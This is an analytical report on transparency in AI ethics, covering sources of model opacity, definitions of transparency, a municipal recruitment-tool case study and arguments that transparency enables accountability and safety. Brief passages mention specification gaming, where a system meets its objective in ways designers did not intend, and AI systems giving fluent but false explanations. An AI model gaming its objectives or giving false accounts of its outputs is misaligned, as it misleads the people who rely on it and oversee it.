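# Transparency as a condition for interpretable, explainable, accountable and safe AI

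## Why AI systems are hard to see into, and why ethics frameworks ask for transparency

In discussions of artificial intelligence (AI), transparency means that people who have a use for information about an AI system can get that information and understand it. They may be engineers who maintain the system, officials who regulate it, or people whose loan applications it scored. Governments, companies and professional bodies have issued at least two hundred sets of ethical principles for AI, most of them since 2016, and transparency is among the most common principles. Many writers also expect the other values to depend on it, because they think transparency will make AI systems interpretable, explainable, accountable and safe. One reason for the demand is that the people who build a modern AI system often cannot say how it arrives at its outputs.

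### What a trained model is

In ordinary software, a programmer writes the rules. A bank's program might refuse a loan to any applicant whose debts exceed half a year's income, and anyone who can read the code can find that rule. The core of most current AI is instead a model, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called parameters, and a training procedure sets those values.

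Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, describe the procedure for neural networks, the kind of model behind most current systems. A network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron takes the numbers $x_1, \dots, x_n$ that reach it from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results together with a constant $b$, and puts the sum through a fixed function $\sigma$, so that its output is

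$$\sigma(w_1x_1 + \dots + w_nx_n + b).$$

The engineers choose how many neurons there are, how they connect and what $\sigma$ is. They do not choose the weights. These begin at some initial values, and the training procedure then runs the network on examples for which people have already supplied the right answer, say photographs of animals paired with the animals' names. A loss function measures how far each prediction lies from the right answer. A learning algorithm, usually some version of a method called gradient descent, then changes all the weights a little in a direction that lowers the average loss over the examples,

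$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathcal{L}(f_w(x_i), y_i),$$

where $f_w$ is the network with its current weights, $x_i$ is now a whole example and $y_i$ its right answer. After many rounds of this the engineers try the network on examples they had held back. If it does well they accept it, and if it does badly they change some settings and train again.

Developers can train and test a neural network without knowing what a given weight does. The final test checks whether the answers are right, so a network can pass even if no one has examined how it reaches them.

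Language models, the systems behind chatbots, start from the same idea, but their task is to predict what comes next in a text, so the text itself supplies the right answers. The leading models have hundreds of billions or trillions of parameters, according to *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026). Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, writes in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) that training produces strategies for solving problems, that these strategies are spread over billions of computations for every word of output, and that they "arrive inscrutable to us, the model's developers".

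Engineers call a device a "black box" when they can observe its inputs and outputs but not its workings. Mittelstadt, in *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, applies the term to a trained model in two situations. The observer may have no access to the model's internals, or may have full access but find them too complex to interpret. Several companies, for example, let anyone download all the weights of some of their models, but these models are still black boxes because the weights are a very long list of numbers.

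### Three sources of opacity

Opacity is whatever makes a system hard to know or understand. *Moral transparency of and concerning algorithmic tools* (Hayes, van de Poel and Steen, 2022) traces it to secrecy, lack of expertise and complexity. Jenna Burrell made a similar division in her 2016 study of opacity in machine-learning algorithms.

Some AI systems are hard to see into because their owners keep them secret. A company may withhold a model's workings to protect its intellectual property, or because people who knew the workings could game the system. A fraud filter, for example, is much less useful once fraudsters know what it looks for. Sometimes even the system's existence is secret, as with the surveillance tools that Hayes and colleagues mention, which Edward Snowden's leaks exposed. They also retell the story of the American retailer Target, whose algorithm inferred from a teenage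 girl's purchases that she was pregnant. The baby coupons that followed revealed the pregnancy to her father, and the girl may never have known that anyone was drawing such conclusions from her shopping.

Even when nobody is hiding how an AI system works, it remains opaque to people without technical expertise, and most people cannot read code. Burrell called this "technical illiteracy". *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) reasonably objects that human limits go beyond illiteracy. Even skilled reviewers run out of time, because developers may retrain a model within months or even weeks and make the old version obsolete before anyone has finished examining it.

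Large AI models are so complex that even experts struggle to understand them. A model contains millions of interdependent values, and an expert cannot simply look up what each one means. The difficulty remains despite any progress researchers have made. Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* quotes the 2026 edition's statement that even developers often find it difficult to predict how general-purpose models will behave and how they acquire new capabilities.

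Stein and Raidl offer the clearest argument that complexity causes opacity independently of secrecy. They separate prediction opacity, which is ignorance of what patterns in the world a trained network encodes, from learning opacity, which is ignorance of how its weights came to develop as they did. A network's designers can watch every weight at every step of training and still be surprised by what happens, so lack of access cannot be the only cause of opacity. One such surprise is "grokking", where a network that seems only to have memorised its training examples begins, long afterwards, to handle new ones correctly.

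Stein and Raidl's own explanation of this opacity draws on the study of complex systems in the natural sciences. Training is sensitive to the training data and to the initial weights, so a small difference in the starting weights can grow into a large one. It also involves feedback, since each change to the weights depends on the changes before it. Stein and Raidl argue that removing these properties would require fundamentally changing how machine learning works, and they conclude that some opacity may be irreducible. Their caution is justified, since meteorologists cannot follow every parcel of air but still know a good deal about storms. The argument looks strongest for the fine detail of training, the path of each weight, and weaker for coarser questions such as how quickly training settles down. Stein and Raidl deliberately leave open which level of detail "understanding" requires.

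Requiring companies to publish more information reduces secrecy, and plainer writing helps people who lack expertise. Neither directly solves the problem of complexity, which causes much of the dispute over what transparency can achieve.

### Humphreys's definition of epistemic opacity

Philosophers of science encountered this problem before neural networks became common. Humphreys (2008), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, wrote about computer simulations, which take far more steps to get from a theory to its results than any person or team could check. He called a process *epistemically opaque* to a person at a given time if the person does not then know everything about the process that bears on whether to believe its result. The process is *essentially* epistemically opaque to that person if their nature makes it impossible to know all of this.

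On this account, a system's opacity is relative to who is trying to understand it and when. A credit-scoring model can be opaque to an applicant but less opaque to an auditor who has spent a month with it. Humphreys remarks that if mathematicians found exact solutions to equations that now need a simulation, that step would no longer be opaque.

Under Humphreys's definition, one missing piece of relevant knowledge is enough to make a process opaque, so a car engine is opaque to most drivers. He notes that partial and full opacity could also be defined, but leaves this to the reader. The definition depends heavily on what counts as relevant. In his example of a mathematical proof, one reader counts a step as part of the justification while another finds it too trivial to state. Hayes and colleagues think the definition leaves relevance unclear, and they largely prefer a rival account that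 defines opacity by how difficult something is to know and understand. That account allows for degrees of opacity, focuses on the barriers to knowledge rather than on what a person happens to know, and lets relevance depend on the purpose of the inquiry. Someone checking whether a credit model penalises certain postcodes does not need to know what each weight does, so a model may be opaque for one purpose and clear enough for another.

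*Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) applies Humphreys's idea to deep neural networks, which have many layers. It uses the philosopher Kathleen Creel's distinction between knowing how an algorithm works as a whole, how a programmer implemented it in code, and how a particular run went, on what hardware and with what data. An engineer may have the code and a complete record of the run and still not know how the algorithm works as a whole. Humphreys returned to the subject in 2021 with the term "representational opacity", which *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) explains as an inability to tell how a network represents the thing it makes predictions about. A physicist can usually say which term in an equation stands for friction, but nobody can say what an arbitrary weight in a network stands for.

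### What ethics frameworks ask for

The word "transparent" has two opposing meanings. Turilli and Floridi (2009) explain in *The ethics of information transparency* that people in business ethics and information ethics call something transparent when information about it is visible. Computer scientists more often call a process transparent when the user does not notice it, as when a file opens in the same way whether it is stored on the user's own machine or on a server in another country. A scoring program that runs unnoticed behind a shop's website is transparent in the computing sense but opaque to the customer in the ethical sense. Ethics frameworks use the word to mean that information is visible.

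Two surveys found that transparency was the most common principle in AI ethics documents. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, coded 84 documents and found transparency in 73, followed by justice and fairness (68), avoidance of harm (non-maleficence, 60), responsibility (60) and privacy (47). No principle appeared in all 84. Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues (2022), in *Worldwide AI Ethics*, covered 200 documents from 37 countries and grouped transparency with explainability and auditability. This category ranked first overall and appeared in 89.5% of the documents from government bodies. In that survey, transparency was outside the top ten in the documents from 2014 but became the dominant concern in those from 2018.

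These counts need careful interpretation. Smaller surveys that Corrêa and colleagues review rank other principles first, such as fairness in a set of 36 documents, and both large samples lean heavily towards Europe and North America. The categories are also broad. Jobin and colleagues counted explainability, interpretability, communication and disclosure as transparency, but put safety under non-maleficence and accountability under responsibility. The figure of 73 therefore does not show how many guideline writers wanted models that a person can follow and how many would have accepted a notice on a website. The documents also differ widely on what organisations should disclose, with proposals ranging from source code to a system's limitations to the money invested in it. One guideline proposed ensuring that AI fulfils public expectations instead of demanding that it be understandable.

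Turilli and Floridi describe transparency as a condition for other ethical principles. Jobin and colleagues suggest that this role may partly explain its popularity, since people with quite different aims can all want it. Corrêa and colleagues guess that transparency is popular because research on making models interpretable was older and better established than research on most other ethical problems of AI, and people are more comfortable showing concern about a problem they have some idea how to begin solving. Neither team tested its explanation, and both could be true.

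In *AI Transparency*, Sebastião and Dias (2025) compared four influential official texts from 2017 to 2024. They examined how each text presents transparency, who has to provide it, and whether accountability is "soft" (organisations must answer for what they do) or "hard" (they can also face punishment or have to pay compensation).

| Text | What it asks for | Who must provide it | Accountability |
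|---|---|---|---|
| China's Next Generation AI Development Plan (2017) | A system of traceability and accountability | Central government, by implication | Soft, with no clear duties |
| OECD Recommendation on AI (2019) | Information that lets affected people understand and challenge an outcome | "AI actors" in general | Soft |
| US Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights (2022) | Plain-language notice and explanation | Designers, developers and deployers | Soft |
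| EU AI Act (2024) | Clear instructions for organisations that use high-risk systems; notice to people who are dealing with an AI | Providers and deployers | Soft and hard |

The reading of the Chinese plan is the least certain, because Sebastião and Dias write in one place that the plan emphasises the importance of transparency and in another that it does not explicitly mention transparency as a focus. Otherwise, it is fairly clear that the texts deal more with a system's outputs and effects than with its inner logic, and that only the European one, which is a law, attaches formal sanctions.

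Guideline writers often conflate interpretability, explainability, accountability and safety, and Mittelstadt warns that the field has no agreed definitions of them. In this report, interpretability is how well a person can follow a model's own steps from inputs to outputs. Explainability is how far anyone can give a person true reasons for a system's outputs, by any means, in terms that person understands. Accountability is a relation in which someone must explain and justify their conduct to a body, such as a court or regulator, that can question them and pass judgment. Safety is a system's freedom from unacceptable risk of harm, whether from malfunction, misuse or the system's pursuit of goals that nobody intended.

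A recurring claim in the frameworks is that transparency is a precondition for these four values. On this view, without information about a system, nobody could follow its workings, explain its outputs, hold anyone to account for it or make it safe. These are four separate claims, one for each value, and some may be true while others are false.

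## What transparency is: information about something, for someone, for a purpose

Whether transparency is a precondition for interpretability, explainability, accountability and safety depends on how it is defined. Proposed definitions range from a company having published something to people understanding a system well enough to act on what they know. Publication alone is easy to achieve but unlikely to guarantee much, while understanding is much harder to achieve and already includes some of what transparency is supposed to make possible.

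### Disclosure and openness

Business ethicists often treat transparency as the result of deliberate disclosure. Turilli and Floridi define it as the possibility of accessing information, intentions or behaviour that someone has intentionally revealed. They distinguish information from data, which become information only when someone turns them into content that is both meaningful and true. On this view, a company cannot become transparent by publishing falsehoods. The figures that the audit firm Andersen produced for the energy company Enron were meaningful, since people could read them, but they were not information, because they misrepresented Enron's finances. The information an organisation discloses should also be comprehensible, accessible and useful.

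Hayes and colleagues object to the requirement that disclosure be intentional. They argue that openness is an attitude, which only people and organisations can have, while transparency is a state of affairs. For example, Snowden's leaks taught the public a good deal about surveillance by the US National Security Agency, although the agency was not open about it. A definition that requires intentional disclosure by the organisation does not adequately describe what the public gained.

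An organisation can also be open without being transparent. If an agency answers a request for records with a million unsorted pages, it has withheld nothing, but the person who asked may be no better informed. *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga, 2025), a study of AI in public services, uses David Heald's distinction between "nominal" transparency, where information is released but its audience cannot understand or use it, and "effective" transparency, where they can. The paper adds that an organisation may release documents on such a scale deliberately, so that nobody finds the interesting ones.

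The leak is a stronger objection to Turilli and Floridi than the flood of documents. They can reply that a million unsorted pages fail their own tests because they are neither comprehensible nor useful. The flood does count against cruder definitions, including one they cite that equates transparency with how complete a company's information is. The leak counts against any definition that requires disclosure to be intentional, because someone who wants to know what a scoring system does can learn it equally well from a whistleblower. Who volunteered the information does matter when judging an organisation's character. Regulators still have to rely mainly on disclosure, because they cannot plan on leaks.

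### An object, an audience and a purpose

Under the definition Hayes and colleagues propose, transparency exists when relevant and understandable information about an object X is available and accessible to an audience A, and is sufficient for A's purpose P. The statement "this system is transparent" is therefore incomplete until someone specifies what about the system is transparent, to whom and for what purpose.

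They illustrate this with a credit-scoring tool. A loan applicant who wants to contest a refusal needs the reasons for that one decision, in terms the applicant can follow. A civil society organisation that wants to check the tool for discrimination needs different information, such as the training data, how staff act on the scores and a comparison of scores across groups. The information can also be about something other than the model, such as the supplier's corporate structure, how a public body bought the tool or the procedure for appeals. Mittelstadt likewise separates questions about a model from questions about the people who made it.

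The information has to meet four requirements, and a case can fail any one of them:

- **Availability** means that the information exists. If a bank manager overrides a credit score and nobody notes why, the bank cannot supply the reason later, however willing it is.
- **Accessibility** means that the audience can get the information. A civil society organisation might ask to see a model that predicts reoffending, in order to assess its fairness, and the company that owns the model might refuse. Information that is very hard to find, such as a footnote in a report that search engines do not pick up, is also poorly accessible.
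- **Understandability** means that the audience could grasp how the pieces of information fit together. An applicant who receives a file with all the weights of a neural network has the information but cannot do this.
- **Relevance** means that the information answers the question the audience has. A clear leaflet about how the bank stores personal data does not help an applicant who wants to know why the bank refused the loan.

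Information is objectively understandable if an expert could grasp it, and subjectively understandable if the particular person who receives it could. Hayes and colleagues want information to meet both standards, so a system that experts can follow may still be opaque to the people it affects.

The list does not include truth, so it does not clearly rule out a bank giving an applicant a clear, accessible and apparently relevant reason that was not the real one. Hayes and colleagues probably mean to exclude this, since they say the information must lead to knowledge, and nobody can know something false. It would still be better to state the requirement explicitly, as Turilli and Floridi do, because AI systems could realistically give fluent but false explanations.

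The definition does not settle who chooses the purpose. A bank could say that its only purpose is to tell customers that it uses automated scoring, and a single sentence on its website would then make the system transparent. Hayes and colleagues partly prevent this with a narrower notion, moral transparency, in which the purpose is to explain how X supports or conflicts with relevant values and goals. That still leaves open which values are relevant and which questions a given person is entitled to ask.

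There is some evidence that audience and purpose make a practical difference. In *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026) surveyed 250 users of generative AI, 94 people who build AI products and 56 policymakers. They asked about model cards and system cards, in which developers describe how they built and tested a system and what its limits are. Only 29% of users knew of or had used system cards, compared with 73% of builders and 68% of policymakers. When asked how well current transparency practices reflected their needs, 28% of users answered "very well", compared with 53% of builders and 49% of policymakers.

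These differences arose even though all three groups ranked accurate outputs and the protection of personal data as top priorities when they use AI. What users found useful also depended heavily on their purpose. In a low-stakes scenario, 12% of users chose a statement of what the system should not be used for as one of the three most useful features, compared with 44% in a scenario about a health question. The comparisons between groups are rough, since the researchers found most of the policymakers through personal contacts and most of the users through an online panel. The survey also measured what people believed was available to them, which may differ from what developers had published. It is therefore weaker evidence of what companies disclose than of whether the disclosure reached anyone.

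Murray-Rust and colleagues call transparency meaningful when it is technically feasible, connects with people's everyday lives and supports the possibility of action. Suppose a driver learns exactly why an automated system issued a parking fine, but the city allows no appeal. Hayes and colleagues could say that the system is transparent to the driver for the purpose of understanding the fine, but Murray-Rust and colleagues would not call this transparency meaningful, because the driver can't use the explanation to contest the fine.

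They are right that information often does little for people who cannot act on it. But it seems better not to include the power to act in the definition of transparency. If the definition includes the ability to challenge a decision, the claim that accountability depends on transparency becomes true partly by definition. It also becomes harder to describe the driver's complaint that the city told her everything but would not listen.

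### Knowing the algorithm, the code and the run

Even an expert with full access to a system can lack some kinds of knowledge about it. Creel's *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* treats knowledge of the algorithm, of the code and of a particular run as three kinds of transparency. In Hayes and colleagues' terms, she subdivides the technical part of X, the thing the information is about. She holds the audience fixed, since she deliberately leaves out secrecy and the difficulties of people without training.

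She calls knowledge of the algorithm functional transparency. Scientists can lack it even for programs that people wrote by hand. For example, climate modellers combine separate models of parts of the climate, such as the atmosphere, oceans and ice, and add "kludges", local fixes with no theoretical justification, to make them work together. After enough of these fixes, the program may no longer carry out exactly the algorithm in the model's description.

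Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out the algorithm. Cosmologists working on the Dark Energy Survey implemented the same calculation with two standard software packages, and the results disagreed. By comparing the two, they found coding errors that other cosmologists had not noticed. Cosmologists had known which calculation they wanted, but not that the code was performing it slightly incorrectly.

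Run transparency can be missing even when the code is correct. When scientists send up telescopes on balloons, cosmic rays can strike the electronics and flip a stored 0 to a 1, an error nobody could discover by reading the code.

Creel argues that a person can have any one of the three without the others. Humphreys had suggested, before the paper on opacity, that a process would become transparent if someone could slow it down and examine each step. Creel replies that an engineer can in principle trace any program line by line, though a long one might take more than a lifetime, and still not see how the steps combine to produce the result. With a small neural network, the engineer could follow every neuron's response to a photograph and correctly predict the label without learning why the network labels photographs successfully.

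Her examples show that someone can know the algorithm without knowing the code, and know both without knowing the run. Her claim of full independence is less secure, because if structural transparency means knowing how the code realises the algorithm, it seems to require knowing the algorithm. The engineer who traces the neural network seems to have a weaker kind of knowledge, of what each step does but not of what the steps do together.

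One of Creel's cases also doesn't fit neatly into her categories. Some American courts use risk scores that rely partly on a person's past arrests. If police arrest members of one racial group more often for the same conduct, the scores reflect that bias. Creel treats this as a matter of run transparency, since the fault is in the data. But a defendant's lawyer could know everything about how the program ran on the defendant's record and still miss the problem, because finding it requires information from outside the computer about how policing produced the data.

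### Transparency as answerable questions

*Transparency as Answerability* (Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang, 2026) offers a way to decide which purposes count, starting from roles such as job applicant, recruiter or auditor. Each role has "legitimate questions", the ones that people in that role need answered to exercise their rights or meet their obligations. A system is transparent to a role if people in that role have enough access to it to settle all of those questions. A bank could not pass this test by choosing an easy purpose, because the applicant's rights determine what the applicant may ask.

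To make "settle" precise, Brännström and colleagues describe a decision process as a network. Its sites hold information, such as a CV or a score, and its channels turn the information at some sites into information at others, as an interview turns a candidate's answers into an assessment. A description of the process usually leaves some details open. Let $S$ be the set of all the ways the process could be arranged that fit the description. A question has several possible answers, and each answer is true in some arrangements and false in others, so let $A_1, \dots, A_k$ be the sets of arrangements in which each answer is true. In simplified form, the description fully settles the question when

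$$S \subseteq A_i \quad \text{for exactly one } i.$$

A description settles a question when every arrangement that fits the description gives the same answer. It partially settles the question when it rules out at least one answer but leaves more than one possible. In both cases, the question's assumptions must be true of the process. For example, "How much did my CV raise my score?" has no answer if the process never uses the CV for scoring.

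That example comes from a recruitment tool that Brännström and colleagues studied. The tool interviews candidates by chat and scores their answers. Its design excludes CVs from the scoring, which fully settles whether it uses them. Whether scoring is automatic remains unsettled, because the description contains four routes from answers to scores, three automated and one through a human evaluator, and does not determine which route a particular candidate's answers took. For how the tool scores free-text answers, the description gives only the label of the step. If that step is a large language model, there may be little more to add, and this is how the opacity of complex models appears in the network.

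To find out what happened to one candidate, a person needs a record of that case as well as a description of the process. Brännström and colleagues compare the description to a manual in a drawer and the record to a wall of live gauges. A person needs the manual to understand the gauges, but it does not contain their current readings. This distinction resembles Creel's contrast between knowing a program and knowing one run of it, except that the process here also includes meetings, managers and paperwork.

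### A municipality considers a recruitment tool

The tool was a commercial product that a municipality was considering. Brännström and colleagues interviewed recruiters, hiring managers, technical staff and representatives of the company for more than ten hours in total. They also read both sides' documents and drew up networks of the municipality's existing process and of the tool.

For senior posts, a recruiter and a hiring manager each scored the CVs on a four-grade scale and then met to agree on a shortlist. Shortlisted candidates took a personality test and had an interview, the recruiter checked their references, and the hiring manager made the final choice. Nobody formally recorded the reasons for the shortlist.

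Brännström and colleagues compared this process with three ways of adding the tool. In the lightest, the tool would only take in applications and filter out people who lacked a mandatory requirement. In the next, its ranking would replace the scores that the recruiter and hiring manager brought to their meeting. In the deepest, there would be no meeting, and the tool would eliminate candidates below a threshold without any person assessing them. The table gives one question for each of five roles and the researchers' verdict on whether someone in that role could get an answer. It omits the lightest option because its verdicts were all the same as those for the process without the tool.

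| Role | Sample question | Before the tool | Ranking goes to the meeting | Ranking alone excludes candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate | How did the criteria affect my result? | Yes, through another role | Partly, through another role | Partly, through another role |
| Recruiter | Does this candidate meet the criteria? | Yes | Partly | No for excluded candidates, partly for the others |
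| Hiring manager | Can I justify this candidate over the others? | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| HR manager | Which steps touch personal data, and can I trace it? | Yes | No | No |
| Appeals assessor | Did staff follow the designed procedure? | No | Partly | Partly |

Most of the changes are for the worse, but the last row improves because the tool keeps records and the shortlist meeting did not. By the researchers' verdicts, the all-human process was already not transparent to any of the five roles, because each role had at least one legitimate question that it could not fully answer. The definition is demanding, since a single unsettled question stops a system from being transparent to a role. The question-by-question verdicts are therefore more informative than the overall one.

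A candidate and an appeals assessor would each see a different part of the process. The automated part of the tool collects the candidate's answers, then scores each one separately. After the chat interview, the candidate would naturally imagine a chatbot that judged the conversation as it went along. A rejected candidate who does not know how the scoring works may not think to ask about the score for a single answer.

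The appeals assessor can see the answers and the scores. Brännström and colleagues imagine a candidate who gave hostile replies to two early questions and excellent replies to later ones, but got low scores throughout. The assessor can tell that something is odd but cannot explain it, because the tool's output does not show whether a human or the automated scorer scored the candidate. A human evaluator takes earlier answers into account, so irritation at the hostile replies might have lowered the later scores, whereas the automated scorer would have scored each answer separately.

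This omission made the answers to many questions less reliable. People cannot safely conclude anything from the scoring process they can see if a score may have come from one they cannot. After the assessment, the company had to disclose which candidates the human evaluators had scored, and the municipality began recording its informal decisions. Both changes made the process more transparent without requiring anyone to look inside a language model.

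The case also shows why it is hard to say who should provide transparency. The EU AI Act assigns separate duties to a provider, which develops or sells a system, and a deployer, which uses it. Here the company knew how the tool produced its ranking but did not control how the municipality would use it. The municipality could not see how the tool scored a free-text answer, although it knew what the ranking would be used for. A candidate who asks whether the process was fair therefore needs information from both. The tool is identical in all three arrangements, but a low rank might have no effect on a candidate in one and end the application in another, so candidates cannot learn how the tool affects them from a document about the tool alone. Brännström and colleagues suggest that regulators should classify risk by the setting in which an organisation uses a system as well as by the product.

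This is a single case and calls for some caution. The researchers decided which questions were legitimate, using the staff's professional responsibilities as a stand-in for a full legal analysis, and also gave the verdicts. Brännström co-owns the auditing firm that was paid to carry out the assessment. The method also depends on an accurate description of the process. If a hiring manager quietly lets friends through, the network will still show that they passed the selection meeting, and the answer to "why was this person shortlisted?" will be definite but wrong. The general point about the two halves of the process does not depend on any individual verdict.

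### Whether a definition can leave out understanding

Brännström and colleagues deliberately set aside whether the person who receives an answer understands it, mainly because the answer has to exist first. If nobody recorded why a panel rejected a candidate, a better-written letter will not help, and a persuasive one could make matters worse by giving an invented reason. They also argue that legitimate questions arise from people's own rights and work, so the answers should be easier for those people to follow than a general technical description.

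The first reason is good because much of the effort put into transparency goes into presentation, so a test that clear writing cannot pass by itself is useful. The second is plausible but unproven. A recruiter's question about a score may be natural even if the true answer involves a language model's internal calculations. In the survey by Smith and colleagues, even the users who knew of system cards rated them less useful than builders did, at 69 out of 100 against 80. But developers do not write those cards to answer one user's question, so the result does not directly test the argument.

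Part of the disagreement may be about what the word "transparency" describes. Greif points out in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency* that people use it both for a property of an AI system and for the situation of the people trying to know something about the system. Brännström and colleagues are mostly concerned with what information a system and its surroundings can supply. They test whether that information is what Hayes and colleagues call available, accessible and relevant, but not whether it is understandable.

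The definition by Brännström and colleagues is too weak to be a complete definition of transparency because it doesn't require the recipient to understand the information. A system could count as transparent to a recruiter who can open every score but has no idea what the scores mean. The researchers accept that such a recruiter does not have "effective" transparency. The extension of their work that they consider most important would connect answers with what people can do with them, which includes understanding them. The omission does no harm if the definition is used to test what must be in place before anyone can understand a decision.

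The definition by Hayes and colleagues is better for asking what transparency makes possible, provided that "information" means true information. It requires information to be understandable, but not that anyone actually understands it, since a person may have a clear explanation and never read it. Organisations can check separately whether people understand. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (2026), a training framework, lists the accessibility of information as one competency and, under a different heading, asks organisations to evaluate whether the information they give users produces adequate understanding.

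## The argument that transparency makes other values possible

Turilli and Floridi call transparency a "pro-ethical condition" rather than an ethical principle, meaning that it can help or hinder people in achieving ethical principles, depending on what an organisation discloses. They therefore think it does not belong in lists of principles, where ethics documents usually put it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), for example, names fairness, transparency, accountability and privacy as the four principles that have survived into legislation.

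### Turilli and Floridi's argument

The first premise is that disclosed information can be ethically neutral. A computer notification that an email has arrived or an upgrade is ready, for example, does not affect anyone's rights or welfare. Economists likewise judge a central bank's openness by whether it makes monetary policy more effective. Turilli and Floridi conclude that transparency is not an ethical principle in itself.

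The premise is true, but the conclusion does not follow from it. Telling a stranger the correct time is also ethically trivial, but most people still count honesty as an ethical principle. The premise does show that disclosing something is not enough to achieve anything of ethical value.

The second premise is that ethical principles relate to information in two ways. Some depend on information, in that people cannot uphold them without it. Turilli and Floridi put accountability, safety, welfare and informed consent in this group. Others regulate information by limiting who may see, use, spread or store it, as privacy, anonymity and copyright do.

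Turilli and Floridi's examples of dependence include two product recalls. In 2001 Ford recalled 13 million Firestone tyres that were prone to blow-outs, and several laptop makers recalled 10 million machines because the batteries could catch fire. Owners could not protect themselves from a fault they did not know about. For accountability, they rely on Mallin, a writer on corporate governance, who held that without transparency "accountability would not exist in any meaningful way".

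When a principle regulates information, transparency helps people know what the restrictions are. Patients can learn from a consent form who may see their records, and readers can learn from a copyright notice what they may copy. A hospital can therefore be open about its privacy rules without revealing anything about its patients.

The third premise is that disclosure can also damage these principles if the information is false, partial or excessive. Turilli and Floridi cite Enron, Tyco, WorldCom and Parmalat, whose partial or false public statements impaired accountability, safety and welfare. They conclude that publishing everything and publishing nothing are both unsafe policies, and that organisations have to judge each case by its likely consequences.

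Enron does not quite fit this premise, because its misleading accounts did not make the company transparent by Turilli and Floridi's own definition. The case is better evidence that a lack of transparency undermines accountability. Their earlier example of medical records shows more clearly how transparency can do damage, since easier access helps researchers save lives but exposes patients to fraud.

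Floridi later extended the idea in *Distributed Morality in an Information Society*, using "infraethics" for the whole set of "moral enablers", which are morally neutral in themselves but can make both good and bad conduct much easier or harder. Trust seems to be one of them, since a gang of thieves needs it as much as a surgical team does.

### Disclosing how the information was produced

Turilli and Floridi also want organisations to disclose how they produced the information they publish. People turn data into information by interpreting it, correlating it and drawing inferences from it, and they can do each of these carelessly or unfairly. Readers of a company's accounts or of published statistics cannot tell whether the publisher collected and interpreted the figures honestly unless they know its methods. To hold a manager accountable for a project, a board needs to know how the project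 turned out and have some reason to believe the report it receives.

Another of their examples is a company that lets people browse the web anonymously. Its customers want to be sure that nobody can link their identity to what they do online. They cannot check this unless the company explains how it handles their traffic.

The demand becomes harder to meet when software does part of the work. An organisation should then explain what its software does as well as what its staff do, including, for instance, what the software checks before it lets someone alter a record and whether it encrypts data in transit. Turilli and Floridi admit that this is difficult, because people state ethical principles in ordinary language and programmers write operations in formal languages far removed from it. Turilli proposed translating each principle into conditions that must hold before a program can carry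 out an operation. A hospital's system might, for example, open a file only if the patient had consented.

That approach suits rules that programmers write, but it is less suitable for trained models. *The Limits of Value Transparency in Machine Learning* discusses three ways in which values enter such models:

- **Problem formulation** is the choice of what the model should predict. Police analysts might choose to predict arrests because they have no direct record of crimes.
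- **Inductive risk** is the risk of being wrong, which forces developers to decide which errors matter more. A screening tool that misses fewer cancers will usually raise more false alarms.
- **Specification gaming** happens when a system meets its stated objective in a way its designers did not intend.

Engineers can report their choices about the first two, but they cannot report specification gaming this way, because a complete and honest account of what they intended would not mention it. This is also a problem for *Towards Transparent Ethical AI* (2025), a roadmap for robotics whose criteria include "ethical transparency", the disclosure of the ethical principles developers built into a system. Disclosing these principles shows what the developers intended, but the system may still behave differently.

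There is also a regress, because an account of how a company produced its figures is itself information, and a sceptic could ask how that was produced too. Turilli and Floridi do not say where this should stop. In practice it usually stops with an auditor or a court that has access to the evidence and a reason to be careful. Even a thorough disclosure policy therefore relies on institutions that can check it.

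### Four meanings of "precondition"

Writers who call transparency a precondition can mean several things. *Towards Transparent Ethical AI* makes three claims that differ in strength: transparency enables people to scrutinise a system, being able to trace decisions is critical for assigning accountability when a medical tool or self-driving car could hurt someone, and transparency helps developers find errors. In the table below, $T$ means that a particular audience has the relevant information, and $V$ means that people have achieved the value.

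| Reading | Claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the concept | The definition of $V$ includes $T$ | A better definition of $V$ |
| Strictly necessary | $V \Rightarrow T$ | One case of $V$ without $T$ |
| Helpful | $P(V \mid T) > P(V \mid \neg T)$ in otherwise similar cases | A comparison that finds no difference, or the opposite one |
| Sufficient | $T \Rightarrow V$ | One case of $T$ without $V$ |

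Turilli and Floridi's argument does not support the claim that transparency is sufficient. Their first and third premises, that disclosure may have no ethical effect or a bad one, count against it. They write only that full disclosure offers the "possibility" of being accountable and of verifying that an organisation respects safety standards.

Informed consent is the clearest case where transparency is part of the concept. A patient who knows nothing about an operation has, by definition, not given informed consent to it. Accountability is similar if it means having to explain and justify one's conduct to someone. *From transparency to accountability of intelligent systems* (Williams, Cloete and colleagues, 2022) discusses a scheme by Koppell that lists transparency as one of five dimensions of accountability, though the paper itself treats transparency and accountability as separate.

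Sturges (2007), in *What is this absence called transparency?*, instead includes accountability in the definition of transparency, as a condition in which knowledge of activities of public interest is revealed "so as to provide the potential for accountability". Sturges therefore does not count celebrity gossip as transparency, however much it reveals, because it doesn't help hold anyone accountable. If either definition is right, transparency and accountability must go together, but only because of how the words are defined. This is little evidence of what would happen if a company published more.

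The dependence premise sounds like a claim of strict necessity, since Turilli and Floridi say that these principles require "some amount of information". The tyre recall supports a weaker claim. Owners of the faulty tyres needed to hear about the fault, but this does not show that safety always requires telling the public, since a driver can be safe on good tyres without knowing anything about them.

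The argument depends largely on who is supposed to have the information. It is hard to deny that someone, such as the manufacturer's engineers, must know a good deal about a tyre to make it safe deliberately, but that gives no reason to publish anything. The much stronger claim that the public must know is usually false for tyres. People who say that safe AI requires transparency should therefore specify whether they mean transparency to developers, regulators or everyone.

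For principles that regulate information, the evidence supports only the claim that transparency helps. A hospital that keeps records confidential but never tells patients its rules still protects their privacy. If it tells patients the rules, they can notice when staff break them.

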